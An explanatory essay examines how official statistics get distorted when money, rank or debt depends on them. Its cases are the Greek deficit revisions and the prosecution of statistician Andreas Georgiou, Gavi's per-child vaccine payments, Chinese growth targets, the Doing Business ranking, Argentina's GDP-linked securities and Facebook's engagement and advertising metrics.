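The ratio can also change when GDP is revised. Between April and October 2007, Greece's reported debt ratio for each year from 2003 to 2006 fell by about 9 per cent of its previous level. The similar fall in every year suggests that GDP was revised upward, which lowers the ratio without any change in borrowing. Such a revision can be legitimate, but it also makes a government look better against a limit set as a share of GDP.

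### Three figures for 2008

In April 2009 Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat validated it. On 2 October Greece raised the figure to 5.6 per cent. Two days later the governing conservative party, New Democracy, lost an election to the socialists, and on 21 October the finance ministry had the statistical service send a third figure, 7.7 per cent. Together the revisions added €6.3 billion to the reported deficit. The table lists the main items and the European Commission's judgement of each.

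| Item | Problem | Added to the 2008 deficit | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on debt | The accounting office reported €45 million of accrued interest, though its own debt division had calculated €495 million | €450 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Cancelled swaps | The office left lump sums from ending these financial contracts in revenue | €210 million | Deliberate misreporting |
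| Abolished special accounts | The office counted money transferred from other government accounts as revenue | €300 million | Deliberate misreporting |
| Loan guarantees | The office recorded no spending on a guarantee when it expected the borrower to repay | €218 million | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Taxes | The statistical service overestimated receipts for early 2009 that belonged to 2008 | €650 million | Probably an error of method |
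| Social security and local government | Greece had reported too large a surplus | €600 million | Greek explanation insufficient |
| Hospital debts | The statistical service left out unpaid bills; the ministry later ordered a large addition | €2,600 million | Deliberate misreporting, then a wrong decision on method |

The interest payments are the clearest case. The accounting office's debt division had held the correct figure since March 2009, so ignorance cannot explain the office's failure to report it in April or on 2 October. The Commission attributed three items in the table to deliberate misreporting by the accounting office. These are well documented, but they total €960 million, or 0.4 per cent of GDP, which is less than a sixth of the total revision.

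Officials first understated the hospital debts, then added an amount they could not justify. A survey had found about €3.3 billion of unpaid hospital bills for 2005 to 2008, but the statistical service recorded only €2.3 billion. After the election, the finance ministry ordered it to add another €2.5 billion. Nobody knew the true total, and the ministry gave no reason for assigning the whole addition to 2008. The statistical service objected. Its head told Eurostat that the accounting office had earlier given him figures implying a deficit of 6.7 per cent, and that he was then told to hold them back until after a meeting with the minister. The ministry's final figure was one percentage point higher, a difference almost exactly the size of the €2.5 billion added for hospitals.

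An incoming government gains by assigning old bills to its predecessor's last full year, because the bills then do not count against its own time in office. The Commission did not say that this was the ministry's motive. But the new government also entered in the 2008 accounts a €230 million loan that it had cancelled only in 2009, though Eurostat thought the amount might belong in 2008 for a different reason. The gap between the reported and true values, R − T, could therefore be negative under one government and positive under the next.

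### The planned deficit for 2009

On 21 October 2009 Greece also raised its planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP. Both figures were forecasts, because the year had not ended, but popular accounts often confuse the revision with the falsified figures for earlier years. The European Commission attributed the 8.8-point increase to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, but did not say how much each contributed. Eurostat does not check planned figures, so its inspections could not have caught an implausible 3.7 per cent.

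Once the year was over, Greece had to report an estimate of the actual deficit, called the outturn. In April 2010 Eurostat published a figure of 13.6 per cent of GDP, with a reservation. In November it published 15.4 per cent, based on data from the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which had replaced the old statistical service. Only this last revision, of 1.8 points of GDP, took place under Georgiou.

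### Ten visits and five reservations

Between 2004 and the end of 2009 Eurostat made ten visits to check Greek deficit data, and from 2005 it issued five reservations about the data. It gave no other member state comparable attention. The visits improved the figures, as the correction for 2007 shows, and the Greek authorities carried out most of the action plan they had agreed with Eurostat. The plan dealt with technical matters such as survey coverage and the recording of EU grants. The European Commission conceded that even full compliance with it would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009.

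The rules relied on governments to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for fraud. Eurostat could test whether a statistician had applied a method correctly, but it had almost no power over the ministries and hospitals that supplied the data. When it queried the hospital debts in April 2009, the Greek authorities sent official health ministry documents certifying that the reported amounts were the ones the government recognised. Eurostat then validated the 5.0 per cent deficit figure, using supporting evidence from the same government that had reported it.

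After the scandal of 2004, the Commission had asked for systematic visits to every member state and a general right to the information it requested. The member governments, whose own figures would be inspected, allowed visits only where Eurostat saw a substantial risk, and said that these should not go beyond "the purely statistical domain". Eurostat gained stronger powers, including a process that could lead to fines, only after the Greek crisis.

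The Commission had an interest in blaming its weak powers, since its own office had approved the April figure. Its report is still fairly candid. In it, the Commission admits that the approval did not seem appropriate in hindsight, that Eurostat in principle had legal means to obtain many documents, and that wider powers would have reduced the risk of false reporting but not removed it. The Commission also recommended making the statistical service independent and making named senior officials responsible for the data they supplied.

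### The charge that Georgiou inflated the deficit

Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the IMF, became president of ELSTAT on 2 August 2010. On 10 November he sent Eurostat the revised 2009 deficit figure. Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* dates the start of the criminal investigation to September 2011. The investigation led to two main sets of proceedings, one about whether the figure was false and the other about whether he should have asked his board before sending it.

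In the first case, his accusers said he had inflated the deficit and so forced Greece to seek a bailout. The Economist's *Significant figure* gives the alleged damage as €171 billion. The dates contradict their claim, because Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took office. By then the published deficit was already 13.6 per cent, more than four times the limit.

Another version, which fits the dates, is that the higher figure pushed Greece deeper into austerity. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), an opinion piece, attributes this belief to some in New Democracy. A larger measured deficit could well have led lenders to demand larger cuts, but that would not show that the figure was false. New Democracy also had its own reason to dispute the figure, because it had governed for most of 2009.

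The finance ministry's hospital entry a year earlier shows that a Greek deficit could be overstated for political reasons, so the accusation deserved examination. Eurostat, which had examined the data, rejected the accusation. It had attached reservations to the Greek data in October 2009 and April 2010, but it published the November 2010 figures without one and has stood by them since. Eurostat also had a reason to defend the figures, because another false Greek figure would have embarrassed it badly.

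Greek judges also repeatedly declined to send Georgiou to trial on this charge, but prosecutors kept reviving it. At the request of the prosecutor Xeni Dimitriou, the Supreme Court partly revoked a decision to drop the charges, according to Tsiliopoulos's *Former ELSTAT chief to face charges for allegedly inflated 2009 deficit*. In 2017 appeal judges ruled for a second time that he should not face the charges, and Dimitriou had the case reopened, according to Proto Thema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). Xafa reports a third ruling in his favour in 2019.

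### The conviction for not asking the board

The second case concerned Georgiou's conduct in office, not the accuracy of the deficit figure. *Greek supreme court rejects statistics chief's appeal* (Hope, 2018) reports that two political appointees to ELSTAT's board brought the complaint. Prosecutors charged Georgiou with three breaches of duty: keeping a post at the IMF after his appointment, failing to convene the board between November 2010 and September 2011, and releasing the 2009 deficit figure without first showing it to the board or getting its consent. He relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for the content and timing of releases.

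An Athens court acquitted him of all three charges in December 2016. The prosecutor appealed, and on 1 August 2017 the appeal court convicted him of the third and gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence. It held that he had sought an "illegal moral benefit", namely greater power as president, by bypassing the board and making himself almost a one-person authority. Hope reports that the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018, even though its own prosecutor had asked the court to annul it.

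The appeal court's concern about concentrated power had some basis. Nobody inside Argentina's INDEC had been able to stop a compliant director, and a board of independent experts might have done so. But the Greek court faulted Georgiou for not obtaining the board's consent to a result. If a board can refuse consent, its members can block a figure because they dislike it, and some members of this board owed their seats to politicians. A board could instead approve methods in advance and review published figures afterwards, which would check the agency's president without giving anyone a vote on the deficit figure.

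### The judgment in Strasbourg

Georgiou took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in March 2023, on a narrow procedural ground. He had asked the Greek Supreme Court to seek a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on what "sole responsibility" meant, and the Supreme Court rejected his appeal without mentioning the request. In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this silence violated his right to a fair hearing, because a court of last instance must give reasons for refusing such a request.

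The Strasbourg judges did not rule on his guilt, on the deficit figures or on whether the head of an agency needs a board's consent. They wrote that their role did not include examining errors in how national courts interpret the law, and they had already declared his other complaints inadmissible. As redress, they called for Greece to reopen the proceedings, if he asked, so that the Supreme Court could consider his request. His conviction was still in place when the court ruled, although Millet News' *ECHR condemned Greece for violating fair trial* claims that the judgment led to his acquittal.

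Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, reports that the Greek government challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July. The magazine also describes a separate case for "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. A court found against Georgiou in 2017 and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled it in May 2023.

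Georgiou then asked for the breach-of-duty case to be reopened, and by August 2025 the Supreme Court had agreed. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed the decision, and the American Statistical Association (2025) dated the hearing 19 September 2025. On 14 September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction. The same day, bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) also reported the annulment, but its summary is so similar that the two reports hardly count as separate confirmation.

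How much the annulment protects other statisticians depends on its grounds. A ruling that the head of an agency alone decides what to publish would protect Georgiou's successors from the same charge, but a ruling that his trial was defective would not.

### How punishment discourages corrections

Before 2010, no single person was clearly responsible for Greece's deficit figure. Several offices contributed to it, often without signatures, and the European Commission complained that responsibility was diffuse. The reform made it clearer that ELSTAT's president was responsible. This made it easier to hold someone accountable for a false figure, but it also gave people who disliked an accurate figure someone to prosecute.

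A statistician who finds an error in an old figure can correct it or leave it alone. Suppose q is the chance that someone else discovers the error, S is the penalty for having left it, and C is the expected cost of publishing the correction, including legal fees and years in court. A statistician who considers only personal risk will keep quiet when

q × S < C.

Prosecution raises C even when it ends in acquittal. Georgiou's sentence was suspended, but he spent about fifteen years under investigation, on trial or trying to overturn a conviction. The old Greek system kept q × S low because Eurostat could not inspect the underlying records and nobody could identify who was responsible for a figure.

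The pressure is also likely to be one-sided. Few people would prosecute a statistician for finding that the deficit was smaller than the government had said. Suppose first estimates of the deficit are wrong by one point of GDP, half the time too high and half the time too low. If the agency corrects every estimate that is too high but only half of those that are too low, the published deficit will be too small by a quarter of a point on average. This can happen without an order from any minister, and an auditor who examines any one of the uncorrected figures will find an honest first estimate that nobody revised.

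The Greek case provides much better evidence of the harm to Georgiou than of any effect on other statisticians, since a correction that someone decides against leaves no public trace. His own conduct is evidence against the simple argument that prosecution deters statisticians. He stayed in office until August 2015, nearly four years after the investigation began, and did not retract the 15.4 per cent figure. Support from statistical associations abroad may also have made others in his position less inclined to stay silent. But anyone considering a similar correction now knows what happened to him, and a person unwilling to take that risk can decline the job.

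Developers who train an AI system on a country's past deficits could not see this bias, because a deficit that nobody dared to revise looks the same in the data as one that needed no revision. A missing month in a price index, by contrast, leaves a gap that developers have to deal with.

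## Whether attaching money or rank to a statistic gets it falsified

A developer who makes a statistic an AI system's target gives other people a new reason to care about the figure. A ministry might get a larger budget because of it, or a governor might get a promotion. Governments and aid agencies have tied rewards to statistics for decades, and in several cases researchers have compared the rewarded figure with one from another source. The rewarded figure has usually improved more, but it is harder to establish that the reward was the reason.

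### Twenty dollars per child

Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies and private donors, has paid for vaccines in poor countries since 1999. One of its programmes gave governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). Health ministries took the counts from their own clinics, and a ministry that reported 100,000 more such children than in its baseline year earned $2 million.

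Household surveys provide a second count of vaccinated children. Interviewers visit a sample of homes, look at the children's vaccination cards and, where a card is missing, ask the mother. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, 2008) compared survey estimates with official reports for 193 countries between 1986 and 2006. Officially reported coverage rose from 81 to 90 per cent after Gavi's launch, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). The surveys showed a rise from 70 per cent in 2000 to 74 per cent in 2006.

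Governments in the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi paid $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. According to Malaria Matters, a blog that quotes the Washington Post's account of the study, two out of three countries in the programme over-reported. The surveys still found millions of additional vaccinated children, so the programme may have increased vaccination as well as exaggeration.

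An official count can be too high without anyone lying. Clinics divide the doses they give by the number of children in the district, which often comes from an old census. They may also count doses given to older children or to families from elsewhere. Surveys have errors too, because families lose vaccination cards and mothers misremember. Lim's range for the true number of additional children was 5.7 to 9.2 million. GAVI replied to the study by endorsing a commentator's call for research into why the two sources disagree, and WHO and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates. Those estimates draw partly on countries' own reports, so they are not a fully independent check.

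The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) interpreted the results as a sign that many countries had inflated their figures in response to the payments. Gavi froze the payments within days because of this possibility, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008).

In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) separated the effect of payments from that of careless record-keeping by comparing two vaccines in African countries. Gavi paid a reward for DTP3 vaccinations but not for measles vaccinations, and the same clinics and ministries recorded both. Once the payments began, official DTP3 figures moved further above the survey estimates than the measles figures did. An outdated census would have distorted both vaccines' figures, so it cannot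 easily explain the difference.

Their other example comes from primary schools. When governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment began to exceed what household surveys found. Head teachers had the incentive to inflate enrolment, and they misled the education ministry that published the total, among others. A minister can therefore release a false figure in good faith, and making the national statistics office independent of the minister would not prevent this.

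### Chinese growth targets

Local officials in China have long competed for promotion partly on economic growth, and each level of government sets a growth target. Local governments also collect much of the data used to calculate GDP. *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that far more local governments reported growth at or just above their target than just below it.

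Officials adjusting disappointing figures would produce this bunching, but honest behaviour can also produce some of it. A mayor who is slightly behind in November can bring forward a road project and raise output before the year ends. A cautious government can also set a target it knows it will reach.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) checks reported output against value-added tax records, which firms have less reason to inflate because they would owe more tax. China's national statistics bureau already marked down the figures local governments reported before it calculated national GDP. Chen and colleagues find that this correction was about right until 2008 but too small afterwards, so official figures overstated national growth by somewhat under two percentage points a year. Their estimate depends on a stable relation between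 tax receipts and output, which better tax enforcement could change.

In January 2017 the governor of the north-eastern province of Liaoning admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal data between 2011 and 2014. But practically every Chinese locality had a growth target, so nobody can test whether the targets caused the falsification by comparing these places with similar ones that had none. Officials were later also judged on air-pollution readings, and people outside the government could measure the pollution themselves.

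### Night-time light in democracies and autocracies

Satellites record how much light each country emits at night. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and no statistics office can edit the images. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used them to compare 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, his model is

change in reported GDP = (β + γA) × change in light,

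where both changes are in logarithms, A is a score for how authoritarian the country is, and the model also allows for fixed differences between countries and for events that affect all of them in a given year. If governments everywhere reported equally honestly, and light tracked output in the same way everywhere, γ would be zero. Martínez found it to be positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in an autocracy. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, which would turn true growth of 4 per cent into a reported 5.4.

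The calculation relies on light having the same relation to output in democracies and autocracies. An autocracy whose growth comes from mines or heavy industry might produce more without becoming much brighter, and older satellite sensors could not register further brightening in city centres that were already very bright. Martínez tests many such explanations, including economic structure and the capacity of the statistics office, and the result holds. These tests cannot rule out every difference between democracies and autocracies, and an average over dozens of countries cannot show that any particular one falsified its figures.

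Poor countries qualify for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's International Development Association until their income per head passes a threshold, so a government near the threshold has a reason not to exaggerate its growth. In a further test, Martínez found that autocracies overstated their growth more after passing the threshold. The same kind of government apparently reported differently once exaggeration no longer put its aid at risk. This is better evidence for the effect of incentives than his basic comparison, which mainly contrasts governments that face critics, courts and a free press with governments that do not.

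### A ranking altered by its own publisher

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments advertised their rank to investors and drafted reforms to improve it. In September 2021, WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reported that staff had changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions under pressure from their superiors. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but without the changes it would have fallen to 85th. The Bank published WilmerHale's findings and cancelled *Doing Business* on the same day.

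The Bank published this ranking, not the governments being ranked, but it had a reason to please them. It was negotiating a capital increase at the time and needed the support of its members, including China. WilmerHale attributed pressure over the Chinese data to aides of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva denied acting improperly. By 2021 she headed the IMF, whose board reviewed the allegations and kept her in office.

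The Bank's 2020 review also concluded that Azerbaijan should have ranked 28th in the 2020 edition, where it appeared 34th. A wrong figure can therefore hurt the party it describes. But *Doing Business* is a single ranking, and it is famous because the alterations came to light. It shows that rank can bring pressure on an outside measurer, but not how often that pressure succeeds.

### Argentina's growth-linked securities

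Gavi could suspend its payments when it distrusted the counts. Argentina's GDP-linked securities left less room for judgement because a contract set the formula. Argentina owed the money, and its own statistics agency, INDEC, supplied the figures, while its own finance officials applied the formula. This is the closest precedent for an AI system that follows a fixed rule using an interested party's figure.

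Argentina issued the securities in 2005 and 2010, when it exchanged defaulted debt for new bonds worth much less. Popplewell (2024) recounts in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* that some creditors thought the government's growth forecasts were too low. The securities offered them a share of any growth above the forecast. The euro-denominated securities are governed by English law and run until 2035.

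The contract contains a table with a base-case level of real GDP, B, for every year from 2005 to 2034. Real GDP, G, values each year's output at the fixed prices of a base year, originally 1993. Holders receive a payment for year t only if

- Gₜ > Bₜ, so that the economy is larger than the table assumed;
- Gₜ/Gₜ₋₁ > Bₜ/Bₜ₋₁, so that it has also grown faster than the table assumed;
- total payments stay within 48 per cent of the securities' face value.

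If a year passes all three tests, then

payment = 5% × (nominal GDP − nominal base-case GDP) × 0.015387 × face value held,

converted into euros, with both GDP figures in billions of pesos at current prices. The amount depends on the whole excess over the base case, so a government that misses the growth test by a tenth of a point pays nothing, while one that passes by a tenth may owe more than a billion euros. The EU's 3 per cent deficit limit creates a similar cliff, though with less certain consequences.

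Argentina paid about $10 billion under the securities, but nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was 0.85 and 1.9 per cent. The dispute concerned 2013.

### The new base year

Statisticians periodically rebase GDP, replacing the old prices with newer ones and usually updating their methods and sources. This can change the growth rate without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose one group of industries grows by 10 per cent while the rest of the economy stands still. If the group accounts for half of output at the old prices but only 30 per cent at the new ones, rebasing lowers measured growth from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

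On 27 March 2014 INDEC published GDP for 2013 in 2004 prices, which showed growth of 2.93 per cent. This was below the 3.22 per cent threshold implied by the table, and in December the economy ministry announced that it owed nothing. INDEC had already published the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices but never published the fourth. An expert for the investors later estimated the fourth quarter from INDEC's monthly activity index, which gave growth of 4.91 per cent for the year.

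The contract anticipated a new base year. It required Argentina to multiply the base-case figure for "each" year by a fraction, with that year's real GDP in the new prices on top and the same year's real GDP in 1993 prices underneath. Argentina argued for a single adjustment, using the fraction for 2012 in every later year, which would have kept the growth rates in the table. Four investment firms argued that the fraction had to be recalculated annually. The required growth for 2013 would then be

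1.0322 × 1.0293 / 1.0491 − 1 ≈ 1.3%,

or 1.26 per cent with the unrounded figures.

| Way of applying the growth test | Growth in 2013 | Growth required | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prices throughout | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| 2004 prices, one adjustment (Argentina) | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| 2004 prices, annual adjustment (investors) | 2.93% | 1.26% | Yes |

The 2.93 per cent figure appears on both sides of the investors' test and cancels out, so the result depends only on whether growth in 1993 prices exceeded 3.22 per cent. On the investors' reading, changing the base year could never affect whether a payment was due.

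### What the London courts found

The High Court ruled for the investors in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023). Picken held that the contract's wording required an annual adjustment and that Argentina's reading would have required adding words to it. He put the sum due for 2013 at €643 million for the four claimants and about €1.33 billion for all holders, plus interest. He also ordered Argentina to keep producing GDP in 1993 prices for the securities. Argentina's lawyers said no country had done this after changing its base year.

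The investors had claimed in the alternative that Argentina acted in bad faith when it produced the GDP data in March 2014. Picken had already found for them on the contract's wording, and he thought it unnecessary and undesirable to rule on so serious an allegation against a sovereign state. The Court of Appeal considered only the wording and upheld his reading in June 2024. In October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported. The London courts therefore found that Argentina had misread its contract, but did not decide whether it had falsified its GDP.

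The judgments contain evidence both for and against the view that Argentina deliberately lowered its 2013 growth figure. The economy ministry had set aside money for a payment in its 2014 budget, before the new series made one seem unnecessary. By the trial, Argentina said it had destroyed the data needed to complete the 2013 figure by the old method. But the IMF had been demanding a new base year since 2011, had censured Argentina over its statistics, and had set a deadline of March 2014. Agencies normally stop publishing the old series after such a change. INDEC also revised 2013 growth down to 2.3 per cent in 2016, after a new government had begun to rebuild the agency following the 2007 intervention. This makes it less likely that the original 2.93 per cent was artificially low.

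Popplewell noted that INDEC might have finished reporting 2013 in the old prices and introduced the new ones in 2014, and that Argentina would then have owed money for 2013. He did not find that INDEC chose the earlier date to avoid the payment, but he regarded the danger of leaving such a choice to the debtor as real and significant. Under English law, he wrote, Argentina could not make the choice improperly or irrationally, but it could still pick the cheaper of two permissible options.

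The annual adjustment removes this temptation but ties the payments to an increasingly outdated picture of the economy. The experts agreed that a newer base year usually brings GDP closer to actual output. In the notation used for the inflation index, the investors accepted a larger T − V, the error that remains when a poor proxy is reported honestly, to give Argentina less scope to choose a convenient definition. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as finance secretary, apparently did not think the arrangement absurd, since he said publicly in 2014, after leaving office, that the securities should pay.

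The protection still relies on the debtor to compile the old series. In March 2026 the investors applied to the High Court for payments for 2017, 2021 and 2022, which they put at €1.58 billion including interest. They allege that the series Argentina produced under the court's order starts in 2013 at a level 12.5 per cent below the one the court had found (*Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants*, issued by their lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, 2026). A lower level makes the first payment test harder to pass. They also said that the 2013 judgment remained substantially unpaid. Maza reported in June that a settlement with other creditors had removed an obstacle to talks (*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026).

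### Whether the stakes caused the false figures

Governments applied for Gavi's money, and those that applied may have differed from the rest. A ministry with poor records, or with officials who already exaggerated, might have been especially keen on a scheme that paid by its own count. A simple comparison of participants with other countries therefore mixes two things:

difference in over-reporting = effect of the payment + difference that already existed.

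Comparing each country with its own past removes any stable difference between official and survey figures, and comparing two vaccines within a country also removes any change that affected both. Suppose official DTP3 coverage exceeded the survey estimate by 4 points before payments for DTP3 began and by 10 points afterwards, while the excess for measles rose from 4 to 6. The payments would then account for about 4 of the 6 additional points. Sandefur and Glassman's comparison deserves more weight than the larger global totals because it uses this method. It could still be wrong if something besides the money changed the recording of DTP3 alone, such as a new register that counted some children twice.

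None of the other cases isolates the reward so well. China has no comparable localities without targets, *Doing Business* is a single scandal, and the London judges did not decide the only question about Argentina's motives. Martínez's result on aid eligibility comes closest, but passing an income threshold changes more than a government's reasons to exaggerate. Together, the studies make it likely that rewards increase over-reporting where the rewarded party supplies the count. They give no reliable estimate of how much over-reporting an AI target would add, because the payments, promotions and loans differed in size and governments differed in how easily they could cheat.

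Argentina's securities also show that the largest financial reward does not always determine how a statistic is falsified. In the years when high reported growth obliged the government to pay bondholders, the IMF complained that INDEC overstated GDP. But Cavallo and colleagues believed the government had falsified GDP partly to avoid those payments. Whichever account is right for a given year, the government had reasons to want a high figure for voters and a low one for calculating its debts. An AI target tied to the figure would add another reason, which could push it up or down.

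## How platforms define, change and withhold their own measurements

Argentina computed the growth figure that determined what it owed, but its creditors could read the formula in a contract, and their expert could estimate the missing quarter from other published data. People outside an online platform rarely have that much information. The company usually defines the metric, holds the only complete records, trains its ranking software on the result and announces how well the product is doing. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the best-documented case because internal papers leaked and advertisers sued. Less has been revealed about its rivals, but that is not evidence that they measure themselves more honestly.

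### Points for a meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. Stray, writing for Partnership on AI, treats the new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), as a proxy for well-being. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would survey a panel of thousands of users and count the interactions they reported as meaningful.

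A panel cannot rate every post in every feed, so Facebook also needed a score it could compute from clicks. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the point system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drawing on internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed.

| What a user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Likes a post | 1 |
| Reacts with an emoji, reshares without text, or replies to an invitation | 5 |
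| Makes a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points did not depend on whether a comment was angry or kind. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook classed all of them as significant, they earned 480,000 points before any multiplier, the same as 480,000 likes would earn.

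To help choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, according to a company document that the broadcaster KEYT describes. People cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. That finding supports the relationship multipliers much more than it supports a thirtyfold gap between a like and a comment.

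The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

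Facebook's own researchers thought other effects outweighed these benefits. Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users felt their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the formula rewarded. One Polish political party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents worked best. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 analysis from outside the company, which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" emoji dominated many pages. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised a Washington Post headline about "five points for anger", with some justification, since Facebook also gave the other emoji reactions five points.

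The parties' accounts are weaker evidence than the reshare data, because a party whose campaigning has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. BuzzFeed's chief executive also complained, but may have had a similar motive, since the company had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

In response to the findings, Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts predicted to attract comments and shares as they were reshared from user to user. Facebook removed it for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but a memo of the meeting recorded that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He had introduced the MSI metric on grounds of well-being, and a material loss in it would now be grounds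 for rejecting a change meant to reduce harm.

Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that a team worked to limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Stray noted that the company had never published an evaluation of whether the 2018 change improved anyone's well-being. Facebook may have counted the points perfectly, in which case R equalled T and the whole error was T − V, the gap between the statistic and the outcome it stood for.

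### Viewing time and advertising reach

Facebook also sold advertising with the help of figures that only it could calculate. For two years it told advertisers the "average duration of video viewed". Toh (2016), in *Why Facebook’s Ad Buyers Are Not Happy Right Now*, explains that the calculation included only views of three seconds or longer. Suppose 100 people start a video, 40 leave after one second and 60 watch for 20 seconds. The average is

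(40 × 1 + 60 × 20) / 100 = 12.4 seconds.

Without the 40 who left, the average viewing time is 20 seconds, or 61 per cent higher. Facebook told the advertising agency Publicis that it had probably overstated its own average by 60 to 80 per cent.

Facebook left views shorter than three seconds out of its calculation of the average time people spent watching a video. Such a threshold is reasonable if the label mentions it. Scott Klein, an editor at the news organisation ProPublica, defended leaving out very short views, arguing that outliers distort averages. Facebook then began including all views, renamed the metric "average watch time" and apologised. It said the error had not affected billing, but advertisers may still have used the figure to decide where to spend.

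Advertisers sued, alleging that the true overstatement was between 150 and 900 per cent. They also claimed that engineers had known about it for more than a year and that the company had followed a "no PR" strategy to conceal it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s bogus video claims just cost it $40 million* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook called the suit "without merit" but agreed to pay $40 million to settle it. The settlement did not resolve whether Facebook had deliberately left the error in place after its engineers noticed it.

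The dispute over reach concerns the word "people". When an advertiser designed a campaign, Facebook displayed its "Potential Reach", which it described as an estimate of how many people the advertisement could reach, but the figure was an estimate of accounts. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that accounts had always outnumbered people, because businesses have accounts, some people have several, and people and bots create fake ones. The error here is in R − T, since an honest application of the stated definition would have counted people.

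The size of the difference remains unsettled. *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2021), by the advertisers' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, put the inflation at 33 per cent or more for the default US audience and at least 10 per cent for targeted ones. The firm's case page, *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, puts Facebook's estimate for young adults in Chicago at about four times the number who had accounts. The suit drew on a trade body's report that Facebook's estimates exceeded the population of every US state, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics*. Meta disputes the advertisers' figures.

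To prove fraud under Californian law, the advertisers must show that the number was inflated, that Meta knew the statement was false and intended people to rely on it, that the advertisers reasonably relied on it, and that this cost them money. Their lawyers say that internal documents from 2017 and 2018 record executives acknowledging the inflation. But Meta removed fake and duplicate accounts and later counted only accounts that had been active enough to see an advertisement in the past 30 days, which looks like an effort to improve the estimate. A company can work on a figure in good faith and still keep a flattering label on it because the label sells advertising.

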